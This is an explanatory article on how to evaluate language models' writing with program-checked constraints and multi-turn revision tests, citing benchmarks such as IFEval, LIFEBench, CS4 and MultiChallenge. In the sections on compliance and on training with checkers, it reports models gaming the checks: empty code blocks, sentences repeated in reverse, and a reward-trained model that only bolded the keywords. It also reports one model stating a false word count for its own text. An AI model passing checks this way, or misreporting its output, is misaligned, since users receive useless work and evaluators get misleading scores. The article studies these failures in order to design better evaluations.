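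Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints rather than how to follow constraints in general. That is probably right, but the drop in scores doesn't prove it, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging. A 2:1 ratio of statements to questions would be harder than avoiding commas even for a model that had never seen either constraint.

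### What counts as a word

Word limits are the most natural of these constraints, since editors, teachers and application forms all set them. But a program needs an exact definition of a word, and reasonable definitions give different counts. The sentence "Our well-run clinic – now free – opened in 2019." has eight words if "well-run" is one word, nine if it is two, and ten if the program splits the text at spaces, which counts each dash as a word.

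| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Letters only, hyphenated compounds whole, numerals ignored | 7 |
| Hyphenated compounds whole, numerals counted | 8 |
| Hyphenated compounds split, numerals counted | 9 |
| Anything between spaces | 10 |

The count of 7 follows the rule in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. The paper warns that such choices "change results quietly". The count of 10 follows the rule in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). That rule splits the text at spaces and line breaks, so each free-standing dash counts as a word.

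Formatting causes the same trouble. A program that splits text at spaces counts the hash sign before a heading as a word, and each bullet in a list as another. It counts "x = 3" in code as three words and "x=3" as one. Zhan and colleagues count everything the user can see, including headings and any introductory remark. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, counts only the text between two tags that mark the answer. Her program first removes the marks for bold, italics and headings but keeps bullets, tables and code. Either policy is defensible if the evaluator applies it to every model and, preferably, states it in the prompt. Otherwise a model that uses many bullet points will miss targets that it would have met in plain prose.

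These differences matter most when the target is exact. Zhan and colleagues asked for short factual answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Six of their models also took a version that accepted any length from 8 to 12 words. On average, those six hit the exact target 47% of the time and the range 89% of the time. Among the eleven models in the main analysis, answers that missed the exact target were off by about 1.4 words on average.

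A maximum word count is much easier to meet than an exact one. One of IFEval's sample prompts allows fewer than 487 words to say who built the first artificial ice rink. The sample answer passes with 11 words, so the limit did not constrain it.

For most writing, a range is the sensible choice, because nobody minds if a 500-word speech has 490 words. A percentage is convenient but doesn't suit every length. Ten per cent either side of 500 gives 450 to 550, while ten per cent either side of 8 allows only 8. Any range also has an edge, so a speech of 450 words passes and one of 449 fails. A graded score avoids this. In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, the score for an exact target depends on the relative error d, which is the number of words written minus the number requested, divided by the number requested:

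length score = 100 × e^(5d) if the text is too short, and 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long.

LIFEBench penalises short texts more than long ones because a user can delete the excess. With a target of 500 words, a 450-word text scores 61 and a 550-word text scores 82. That makes sense for users, but an evaluator who sets a length to keep a comparison fair should treat both errors equally.

### Using length to keep a comparison fair

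Stating a length in the prompt is the simplest way to counter a judge's preference for longer answers, but it works only if the models comply. A maximum alone isn't enough, because one model may write 480 words and another 11 under the same limit.

A word-count range still leaves some room for length bias. If answers must be within 10% of 100 words, one can be 20 words longer than the other, and the judges of news summaries mostly chose the longer text when the average difference was smaller than that. The evaluator should therefore still check whether the longer of two acceptable answers wins too often. If every prompt specifies the length, the evaluation also can't show whether a model tends to write four paragraphs when the user wants two lines.

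### How well models keep to a length

LIFEBench tested 26 models from 2025 or earlier on 10,800 prompts in English and Chinese, with length targets from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese). The prompts covered question answering, summaries, reasoning and creative writing. When the target was exact, 23 of the models averaged below 60, the score for a text that is 10% too short or 26% too long. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4. Looser instructions were easier. When the prompt asked for "at most" a given length, 19 models scored above 90, and six did when it asked for "at least" a given length.

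Long texts were much harder than short ones. No model consistently scored above 40 when the target was 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, models stopped early, refused or otherwise gave up in more than 10% of cases on average. Fourteen of the 26 models scored best on creative writing, perhaps because a story is easier to lengthen than a summary.

One cause seems to be that models track the length of their own texts poorly. LIFEBench had models state the word count at the end of each text. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, gave the number from the instruction even when its text was a different length. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports that three small open models estimated the length of their own texts less accurately as the texts grew. Llama 3.1 8B was much better at estimating words than tokens, and it followed word limits better than token limits.

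Newer models still miss exact targets. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, which used models available in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 82%, and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. These figures probably understate what the models can do with more effort. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, and LIFEBench found that reasoning models can draft a short answer, count its words and revise it before replying. The answers in Zhan's tests were a dozen words at most, so the results don't show how well models would hit a target for a 2,000-word story.

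Its more important finding for evaluators is that rankings depend on how the prompt words the limit. Across nine models, the success rate was 55% with "Answer using exactly N words" but 37% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which means the same thing and is just as natural. With the second wording, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 81% to 36% and from first place to fifth. The clumsier "Use no word count except N" also put it fifth, and reversed the order of 24% of the model pairs that were clearly ranked under the first wording.

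The five people who checked the wordings overwhelmingly read them as requests for exactly N words. The effect of wording also depends on the constraint. The "avoid" wording, which did badly on word counts, gave the best results when the constraint was to produce valid JSON, a structured data format. A program can check a text exactly, but a score from one phrasing may not hold for another. Averaging over several wordings is an easy remedy. Asking for a range instead of an exact count also helps, and it cut the largest effect of wording to about nine points.

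### How many constraints?

A single easy constraint barely separates two good models, but an evaluator can make the task harder by adding more. *Joint success* means meeting every constraint of a task in the same text. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and its failures are independent, then

joint success on n constraints = pⁿ.

Suppose one model meets each constraint 98% of the time and another does so 90% of the time.

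| Constraints | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 19 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The gap is widest at 19 constraints and then shrinks, because the weaker model is already failing almost every time and only the stronger one has anything left to lose. For success rates p and q, with p the higher, the widest gap comes at about

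n = ln(ln q / ln p) / ln(p/q).

If two models satisfy each constraint 99% and 98% of the time, independently of the others, the gap between their chances of satisfying every constraint in a prompt is largest with 69 constraints, at 0.25. With ten constraints, the gap is only 0.09. As with ordinary prompts, the right difficulty depends on the models being compared.

The wider gap comes partly from how the results are reported. With one constraint per text, about 66 texts from each model are enough for the expected difference between the 98% and 90% models to exceed its 95% margin of error. With 19 constraints per text, four or five texts are enough if the evaluator scores joint success. Counting how many of the 19 constraints each text met would take slightly fewer texts under independence, so the benefit comes from having 19 observations per text. Joint success does match what a user needs,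 because an application form that limits the answer to 200 words and requires three topics will reject an answer that misses either requirement.

Real models do worse than the formula suggests, because each constraint becomes harder to meet as others join it. Vasileva tested 15 models on 36 types of constraint, with between 1 and 12 in each prompt and programs checking all of them. Averaged over the models, the chance of meeting any particular constraint when there were n of them was close to

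72.0% × 0.922ⁿ⁻¹.

With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. They always produced the required number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so in only 40% of cases over the whole test. Performance dropped much less on constraints that a model can settle once, such as avoiding a particular word, than on those it has to track throughout, such as the number of sentences.

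Vasileva found that failures within one answer were nearly independent, except when constraints depended on the same feature. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences usually also fails an acrostic built from the first letters of its sentences. The joint success rate for eight constraints was 5.7%, far above 0.41⁸ (less than 0.1%), because the 41% is an average over strong and weak models and over easy and hard prompts. If half the texts met each constraint 70% of the time and the other half 12% of the time, the average would also be 41%, but 2.9% of texts would meet all eight constraints. An evaluator should therefore calculate joint success from the texts themselves, not from the average rate.

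GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, met every constraint at once less than 50% of the time when given seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. At eleven constraints, the average was under 2%, so the test no longer separated most of the models. Many of the constraints were hard even alone, such as writing a sentence that correctly states its own length, so a prompt could include more constraints if they were ordinary ones.

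The ranking also depends on the scoring method and the test settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third by joint success but eleventh by the share of individual constraints met. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its reasoning had been using up the lower limit.

### Thirty-nine constraints on one story

In fiction, constraints can also make it harder for a model to produce a good story by retelling one from its training data. Many existing stories feature a dragon, but very few combine a dragon, a love affair and the sea, and almost none would fit ten further details. Mazur's list of ten required elements makes retelling harder in the same way. *CS4*, a 2024 benchmark by Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, goes much further, with up to 39 constraints on a story of about 500 words.

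They started with 100 story requests. For half of them, GPT-4 invented constraints from the request alone. For the other half, it derived them from a human-written story, which ensured that somebody could satisfy them all. Each request came in versions with 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 constraints. GPT-4 also wrote a basic story for each request without seeing the constraints, and the model being tested had to rewrite it to fit them. Starting every model from the same story made the results easier to compare and stopped models from just stringing the constraints together.

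Most of these constraints concern plot, character or style, so no program could check them. Atmakuru and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether a story met each constraint and to grade the story's coherence. They multiplied the two results, each on a scale from 0 to 1, to get a quality score. The table shows the scores for constraints derived from human stories. The three versions of OLMo, an open model, come from successive stages of its training.

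| Model (7 billion parameters) | Quality with 7 constraints | Quality with 39 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| OLMo, before chat training | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, trained on example answers | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| OLMo, also trained on human preferences | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Every model's stories got worse as constraints were added, but coherence and compliance didn't decline together. Between 7 and 23 constraints, Llama 2's stories stayed about as coherent but met 25% fewer constraints. Another model could do the opposite and copy every plot point into the text without connecting them. An evaluation needs both scores to avoid overrating either model.

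A small drop is not a reliable sign of creativity, though the researchers treat it as one, because a model that writes poor stories has little quality to lose. In the table, OLMo before chat training has the second-smallest drop and by far the worst stories. The score with 39 constraints is a better guide.

It's also uncertain whether the drop has anything to do with memorised plots. Training on human preferences raised OLMo's score by 0.16 with 7 constraints but by only 0.04 with 39. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to choose good stories from its memory, which helps less when few remembered stories fit. But models also struggle with long lists of constraints in tasks unrelated to plots, as Vasileva's results show. The median story from the preference-trained OLMo was 843 words, far over the limit, which gave it more room to meet the constraints. The researchers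 didn't have human writers attempt the task, so nobody knows how good a 500-word story with 39 constraints can be.

CS4 uses a model to check its constraints, which gives up the main advantage of checkable constraints, and errors in those checks add up. If a judge is right about each constraint 95% of the time, independently, then a text that meets all ten of its constraints will be marked as meeting all of them only 60% of the time. A program is much safer for checking whether a text meets many constraints at once.

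### Compliance and quality

A text can meet every constraint and still be bad. One example in the IFBench paper is a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. A model has to choose between a usable recipe and a compliant one, and the checking program gives credit only for the compliant one.

Models also satisfy some constraints in ways that defeat the purpose. When Vasileva's prompts required code blocks, 82% of passing answers contained empty ones, including all of those from GPT-5.5. Some models met a rule about the pattern of sentence lengths by repeating their sentences in reverse order. Better checks can close these particular loopholes, but a program that looks for a code block can't determine whether the code is useful.

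Another complaint is that arbitrary constraints test puzzle-solving, as in the speech without the letter E. Pyatkin and colleagues accept that some of their constraints may seem contrived, and Vasileva describes her prompts with twelve constraints as a stress test, since real applications typically combine two to six. The objection applies to constraints that have no bearing on good writing, such as putting every fifth word in French, and not to the method. People do ask for a certain length, for particular facts to be included or for a name to be left out, and a program can check all of these. A better writer will also meet such constraints more gracefully, which a judge can assess.

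However, a program often can't check the constraints that matter most in a real request. Someone giving a speech at their sister's wedding may want no mention of her ex-husband. A program can search for his name, but it won't detect a joke about "second time lucky".

### What training on checkers does to a model

Programs can check these constraints on any number of texts with little computation, so developers use the results as a reward in training. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its win rate on AlpacaEval's ordinary requests fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. GPT-4.1 also preferred the original model's answers to the benchmark prompts when it graded them ignoring the constraints.

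The worst outputs were useless. For example, one prompt combined a maths problem about a flower shop with requirements for at least 972 words, five keywords and some highlighted sections. The model just repeated the keywords in bold and never addressed the problem.

Training on checkable constraints can have side effects on tasks that have none. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on constraint checkers and then gave them competition maths. As training went on, the models more often began with an answer instead of working through the problem, and correct solutions became rarer even when the researchers drew 32 attempts per problem. Most of the change was in the first few tokens of the response. Controlling how a response began changed the chance of finding a correct solution, which suggests that the models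 could still solve the problems but were starting their responses the wrong way.

Wei and colleagues did not measure prose, and they trained each model only once per setting, so their results are indirect evidence about writing. But they suggest a risk that a model rewarded for compact, compliant answers might also open its stories differently, which no constraint checker would detect. A straightforward test would be to have readers compare stories written before and after such training on prompts without constraints.

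### Gate or separate score

The usual response to these objections is to combine the program with a judge, as Pyatkin and colleagues did in training. An answer that failed the program's check got only the program's reward, while one that passed also gained 1 if a reward model graded it above 7, roughly the average grade, and lost 0.5 if not. This brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, close to where it started, and left IFEval at 86.1. But the IFBench score was only 30, so the model lost most of its gains on unfamiliar constraints. The researchers call the combination a good solution, though their results show that it is more of a compromise.

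*VerIF* (2025) describes another combined reward, in which a program checks constraints such as length and a reasoning model checks the rest. A model trained with both parts scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 without the program and 74.7 without the reasoning model. On CFBench, a broader benchmark, removing the program made no real difference (73.0 against 72.0), while removing the reasoning model lowered the score by 13 points. This makes sense, since a program can only help with constraints it can check.

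An evaluation can use constraints as a gate, so that a text that breaks them loses automatically and the judge compares only the texts that pass. A gate suits essential constraints, such as the maximum length of an answer on a form. But a gate with many conditions can largely determine the ranking. Suppose the models from the earlier table, with success rates of 98% and 90% per constraint, write equally good prose, and the judge picks between them at random when both pass or both fail. With two constraints, the first model wins 57.5% of comparisons. With ten, it wins 73%, and most comparisons don't depend on the writing.

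A safer design for a writing benchmark is to use one or two loose conditions, such as a length range, as a pass/fail test and to score everything else that a program can check separately. Multiplying the scores, as CS4 does, loses information. A model with a coherence of 0.9 that meets half the constraints gets 0.45, and so does a model with 0.67 for both, although a novelist and a grant applicant would choose differently between them. Reporting the two scores side by side lets each of them decide.

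## What does asking for revisions over several turns measure?

A *revision task* tests how a model changes an existing text on request, over one or more turns, where a turn is one request and the model's answer. Revisions are easier to score than first drafts because the evaluator knows what should change and can see in the earlier text what should stay the same. The evaluator can check whether the model made the change and kept the rest, and whether the writing is still as good.

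### A story cut and then retold

Suppose a user has a 300-word story about a man who sells his late mother's piano. The buyer's daughter tries it and finds the key that sticks. He drives home, and the last line is "The stool was still on the back seat." The user asks the model to cut the story to 200 words, then to retell it in the second person and keep the ending.

| Question | After the cut | After the retelling |
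|---|---|---|
| Did the model make the change? | A program counts the words and accepts 180 to 220 | A program looks for "you", and for any "he" that still means the man |
| Did it keep the rest? | A judge answers set questions, such as whether the daughter still finds the sticking key | The judge answers the same questions, and a program searches for the last line |
| Is the writing as good? | Readers or a judge compare two models' cuts | Readers or a judge compare two models' retellings |

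The search for the last line works only because the line contains no pronoun. If the story had ended with "He had forgotten to give them the stool", a correct retelling would change "He" to "You" and fail the search. The evaluator also has to decide whether the 200-word limit still applies to the retelling, because the second request doesn't mention length. Someone who has just asked for 200 words probably doesn't want 290, but a fair test would state the limit again.

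A revision test has to score the requested change separately from how much of the original the model kept, because a model can get full marks on either one without revising anything. If the request is to cut a story to 200 words, a model that returns the story untouched has kept everything, and one that writes an unrelated 200-word story has met the limit.

Quality is still the hardest thing to score. To limit length bias, the judge should compare two models' shortened drafts with each other, not with the longer original.

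### When a program reports every error

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested how well models correct a text when they know exactly what is wrong with it. They gave 19 models 480 cases in each of three families of constraints:

- *Exact length* cases set a word count between 10 and 500, and three to five words or phrases that the text had to contain.
- *Lexical* cases required particular words, in some cases at a given position or at the end of a given sentence.
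- *Compositional* cases fixed the number of sentences, and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

The lexical and compositional cases came from COLLIE, so a human-written solution exists for each. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove. The model could revise up to eight times, and the run ended once a draft met every constraint.

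Average success over the three families ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Model size was a poor predictor of success. For example, Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while the 70-billion-parameter version reached 72.6%.

A model might fail at revision only because its first draft was bad. To check this, the researchers had four small models revise each other's drafts on 240 exact-length cases. With Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B itself 15.8%. With Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time and Qwen3 17.1%. Qwen3 did about equally badly with either set of drafts, so its problem was revising. Llama led the other three models by 42 to 77 percentage points in every such comparison. The researchers did not repeat this test with the strongest models.

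Some models hardly react to the feedback. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept the text fixed and varied only how many words the program asked the model to add or remove. Qwen3 30B-A3B left the word count unchanged in about 60% of its edits.

Other models resubmit drafts that the program has already rejected. Depending on the family, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Roughly half to 70% of failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row. Runs with more repetition in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed later.

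Deleting the earlier conversation helped models escape these loops, but they still usually failed the task. With only the current draft and its feedback, Llama 3.1 8B was 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, but its final success rate rose only from 10.8% to 21.7%. More attempts also rarely helped. When 144 failed runs continued to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded.

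### What near-perfect scores leave to measure

The test separates the two best models by their scores after one revision and by the number of revisions each used, but no longer by their scores after eight revisions. The averages below come from the published success rates after each round and count a failed run as eight revisions.

| Model | Exact length, success after 1 revision | After 8 | Average revisions | Lexical, success after 1 revision | After 8 | Average revisions |
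|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4% | 99.6% | 2.2 | 91.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.4% | 99.0% | 2.1 | 64.8% | 98.8% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.1% | 96.2% | 3.1 | 56.0% | 82.3% | 2.7 |

After one revision, Claude Opus 5 was ahead on exact length, and GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead on lexical constraints. The final scores don't show either difference. For a user who has to wait for each new version, the number of revisions a model needs also matters more than whether it meets the constraint within eight.

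Scores on the compositional cases are closer to the maximum. Six of the seven models run through online services ended above 97%, and only 9 of the 21 pairs of these models differed significantly, compared with 20 on the lexical cases. Distinguishing the strongest models more reliably would require harder constraints or fewer allowed revisions.

A model can also pass this test while losing other parts of the text. When Jiang and colleagues additionally required revisions to keep every entity in the draft, Qwen3.7 Plus's success rate on exact length fell from 42.9% to 31.3%, so more than a quarter of the texts that had passed were missing at least one entity. Llama 3.1 70B's rate fell only from 88.1% to 85.2%.

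### What research agents lose when they revise

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied retention. It tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. For each research question, experts listed the points a good report should cover, and a model judge marked each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered.

The agents then received one of three kinds of feedback. For content feedback, a model playing the user asked for a point the report had missed. Format feedback was a request for a change such as bullet points or a short summary. The third kind was a fixed one-sentence request to reflect on the report and revise it.

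Chen and colleagues measured two things. The incorporation rate is how often the agent did what the feedback asked. The break rate covers everything else:

break rate = points whose mark fell after the revision / points at least partly covered before it.

The table gives averages over the five agents.

| Feedback | Incorporation rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|
| One missing point | 92% | 31% |
| A change of format | 93% | 21% |
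| "Reflect and revise" | not applicable | 13% |

Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, individual agents lost or weakened 16% to 28% of what they had covered before. At these rates, an agent asked to add a thirteenth point to a report that covers 12 will probably add it but damage two or three of the others. After content feedback, total coverage fell for four of the five agents on all three sets of questions. Format feedback lowered coverage for every agent, though it should not have affected the content.

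Some of these breaks may come from the judge's inconsistency, because a judge that grades the same paragraph twice can give it a lower mark the second time. But inconsistency can't explain most of them. With the same judge and the same questions, one agent's break rate was only 8.5% when it was asked to reflect, but 38.6% after content feedback.

Citations suffered too. After the request to reflect, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research produced a report with no citations at all 68% of the time.

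The agents lost some of their earlier fixes as conversations went on. In conversations of four turns, they kept following about 90% of each new request, but by the fourth turn Sonar satisfied only 66% of all the requests so far, even though the earlier feedback was still in the conversation.

When Chen and colleagues had a model turn the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, the break rate of OpenAI's agent after content feedback fell from 29.6% to 16.1%. It fell to 10.7% when they handed the revision to a separate model with a search tool. Neither method restored the citations. Asking for several missing points at once also led to fewer breaks than asking for one.

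The agents date from 2025, and the OpenAI one ran on the small o4-mini model, so stronger systems may lose less.

### Editing several versions in one conversation

Users also change their minds and go back to earlier versions. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, tests this in one of its four categories, "reliable versioned editing". In one example, a user adjusts a schedule several times and then refers to the plan as it stood before one of the changes. The model has to work out which version the user means, copy it without inventing anything, and apply the new edit. For the piano story, the equivalent request would be to retell the version from before the cut.

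Each of the 273 conversations ends with a user's request, and only the model's answer to that request is scored. For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final response alone. For versioned editing, a judge using these questions agreed with human raters 95% of the time, while a judge that read the whole conversation and had only general criteria agreed 32% of the time. Models passed only about 19% of these conversations, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with the raters about 81% of the time. The judge with the specific questions did clearly better than that, while the judge with the whole conversation must have passed many bad answers.

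The models' scores are harder to interpret. The versioned-editing category has only 41 conversations, and under automatic grading o1-preview passed 16, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 and GPT-4o 6. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, passed 15. It probably benefited from not being one of the six models used to select the conversations. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of those six had failed, and they acknowledge the bias this creates. All of the models scored here are from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

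A spoken version, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), has 452 conversations and replaces versioned editing with "voice editing", in which speakers change their requests mid-sentence. It still found substantial gaps in frontier models' performance.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Revision also happens when a user supplies the details of a request gradually. Someone might ask for a wedding speech, then mention the three years without contact, then add that it must last two minutes. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models, compared with giving the instructions in one message. Most of the drop came from reduced consistency: a model's score on its better attempts fell by about 15%, while the gap between its better and worse attempts more than doubled.

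Newer models lose slightly less accuracy in multi-turn conversations. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Training can also help. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded models for holding back when they lacked enough information, and its measure of multi-turn performance rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

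The six tasks were code, databases, actions, mathematics, summaries and turning data into text, so the results apply to stories only by analogy. But one likely cause applies to any writing. According to Jiang and colleagues, models can rely too heavily on their earlier answers. A model that wrote a cheerful speech before the user mentioned the three years may just add a paragraph about them, when it should change the tone of the whole speech.

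### Editing until the text breaks

Gwern Branwen's *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* proposes a harsher test called "Camel's Back". A program repeatedly asks a model to edit a text in arbitrary ways, such as making it rhyme, rewriting it as a noir detective mystery or translating it into Japanese. The test ends when the text stops changing, or when a judge model decides that an edit has failed or that the quality is too low. Asking for several edits at once makes the test harder. Branwen expects an uncreative model to run out of ways to change the text, and then give up or ruin it.

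The judge's errors limit how long a run can last. If the judge wrongly rejects one good edit in twenty, even a perfect model's run will end after 20 edits on average. Differences between strong models would then mostly reflect the judge's mistakes. Having people check the edit that ended each run would help, and it would take modest effort because each run has only one such edit.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) seems to report the closest published experiment. It avoids a judge by using edits that a later edit can undo. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the two. The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each of 52 kinds of document, from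 recipes and fiction to Python code. Each edit took place in a new conversation, so a mistake could carry forward only through the document.

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 80.9% for similarity to the originals, Claude Opus 4.6's 73.1% and GPT-5.4's 71.5%. The average over all 19 models was about 50%. Models did worse on ordinary prose, including fiction, than on code. Most of the loss came from rare large errors, and about 80% of it came from round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points. In runs of 100 edits, GPT-5.4 fell below 60%, and the damage never levelled off.

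Scores on short tests were a poor guide to scores on long ones. GPT-5 fell from 91.5% after two edits to 48.3% after 20, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1% to 64.1%. These figures will soon be out of date, since OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% (GPT-4o) to 71.5% (GPT-5.4) in 16 months.

This experiment measures retention very well but hardly measures creativity. A model asked to turn a story into a noir mystery and back would be rewarded for making the smallest changes that still count as noir, whereas Branwen wants to know whether the mystery is good.

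His other stopping condition, that the text no longer changes, is ambiguous. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times in a row. With the model's randomness turned off, the abstracts stopped changing after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default setting, 44% were still changing in the tenth round, though mostly in tiny ways. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and preferred the last version every time. No human readers compared them, and a model judge may have the same preferences as GPT-5.5. An editor who finds nothing left to improve should stop, so an unchanged text is a sign of failure only if the request was for a real change, as in Branwen's test.

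### Whose draft and whose requests?

Having each model revise its own first draft is close to what users experience, but the result depends on both drafting and revising ability. A model that writes a better draft may have less to fix, or only the difficult problems left. Chen and colleagues had each agent revise its own report and asked for a point that report had missed, so the agents faced different requests. Giving every model the same draft isolates revision, as in the exchange of drafts between Llama and Qwen3. For stories, a person should probably write the shared draft, since a model may extend text in its own style more easily, and a judge may prefer it.

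A script gives every model the same requests in the same order, which makes scores comparable, but the later requests may not fit a model's earlier answers. For example, "Bring back the daughter" makes no sense if the model never removed her. A simulated user can adapt, and human annotators found the simulated feedback to the research agents natural and specific. But the simulated user is another model, and its choice of requests can make the test easier for one tested model than for another. MultiChallenge avoids both problems by fixing the whole conversation up to the last request, though the model must then continue from answers it didn't write. For a short test of story revision, the simplest fair design would be a shared draft and a script of two or three requests that fit any reasonable answer.

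The evaluator must also decide which earlier requests still count. In *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), three small or older open models received an initial set of rules: three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. Over the next eight turns, scripted requests conflicted with these rules, for example by asking for a more conversational text. Drift, measured by how far the model's word probabilities departed from those of GPT-4.1, levelled off. In a separate test with simulated customers, reminders of the goal reduced drift. But a model that turns conversational when the user asks for it is following instructions, so the measure may count correct behaviour as drift. Evaluators should specify in the script which rules are permanent.

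Scoring only the last turn takes less work, but it can't show when something went wrong. Scoring every turn requires choosing what to compare each version with. Suppose the piano story has eight details worth keeping. The cut keeps six, and the retelling keeps five of those. Compared with the previous version, the retelling lost one detail in six, or 17%. Compared with the original, the two turns together lost three in eight, or 38%. The 17% figure is fairer to the second revision, but the 38% figure is closer to what the user ends up with. The break rate used for the research agents is measured against the previous version, and the document-editing scores are measured against the original.

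Carrying errors forward also makes scores on a long test depend more on luck, since one detail lost at the start can spoil every later turn. To compare single skills, an evaluator can replace each answer with a good reference version before the next request, but the errors should stay in if the goal is to learn how a model would handle a real editing session.

### Open requests such as "make it funnier"

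Revision tests measure control and retention much more directly than originality. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests with program-checked feedback don't cover subjective goals.

Many real requests for revision are subjective. If a user asks for a funnier story, no program can check whether the revision is funnier, and a model may judge humour poorly. The evaluator can still ask readers which of two revisions of the same story is funnier, and separately check each revision against the original. If the original is about a man who sells his piano, for example, he should still sell it in the revision. Without the second check, a model could win by replacing the story with a good joke.

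A retention score can also be too strict. A good editor might make the story funnier by cutting the drive home, but scoring against a list of eight details would count that as a loss. Checking only what the user asked to keep would avoid this, but users rarely say what they want to keep until a revision removes it.
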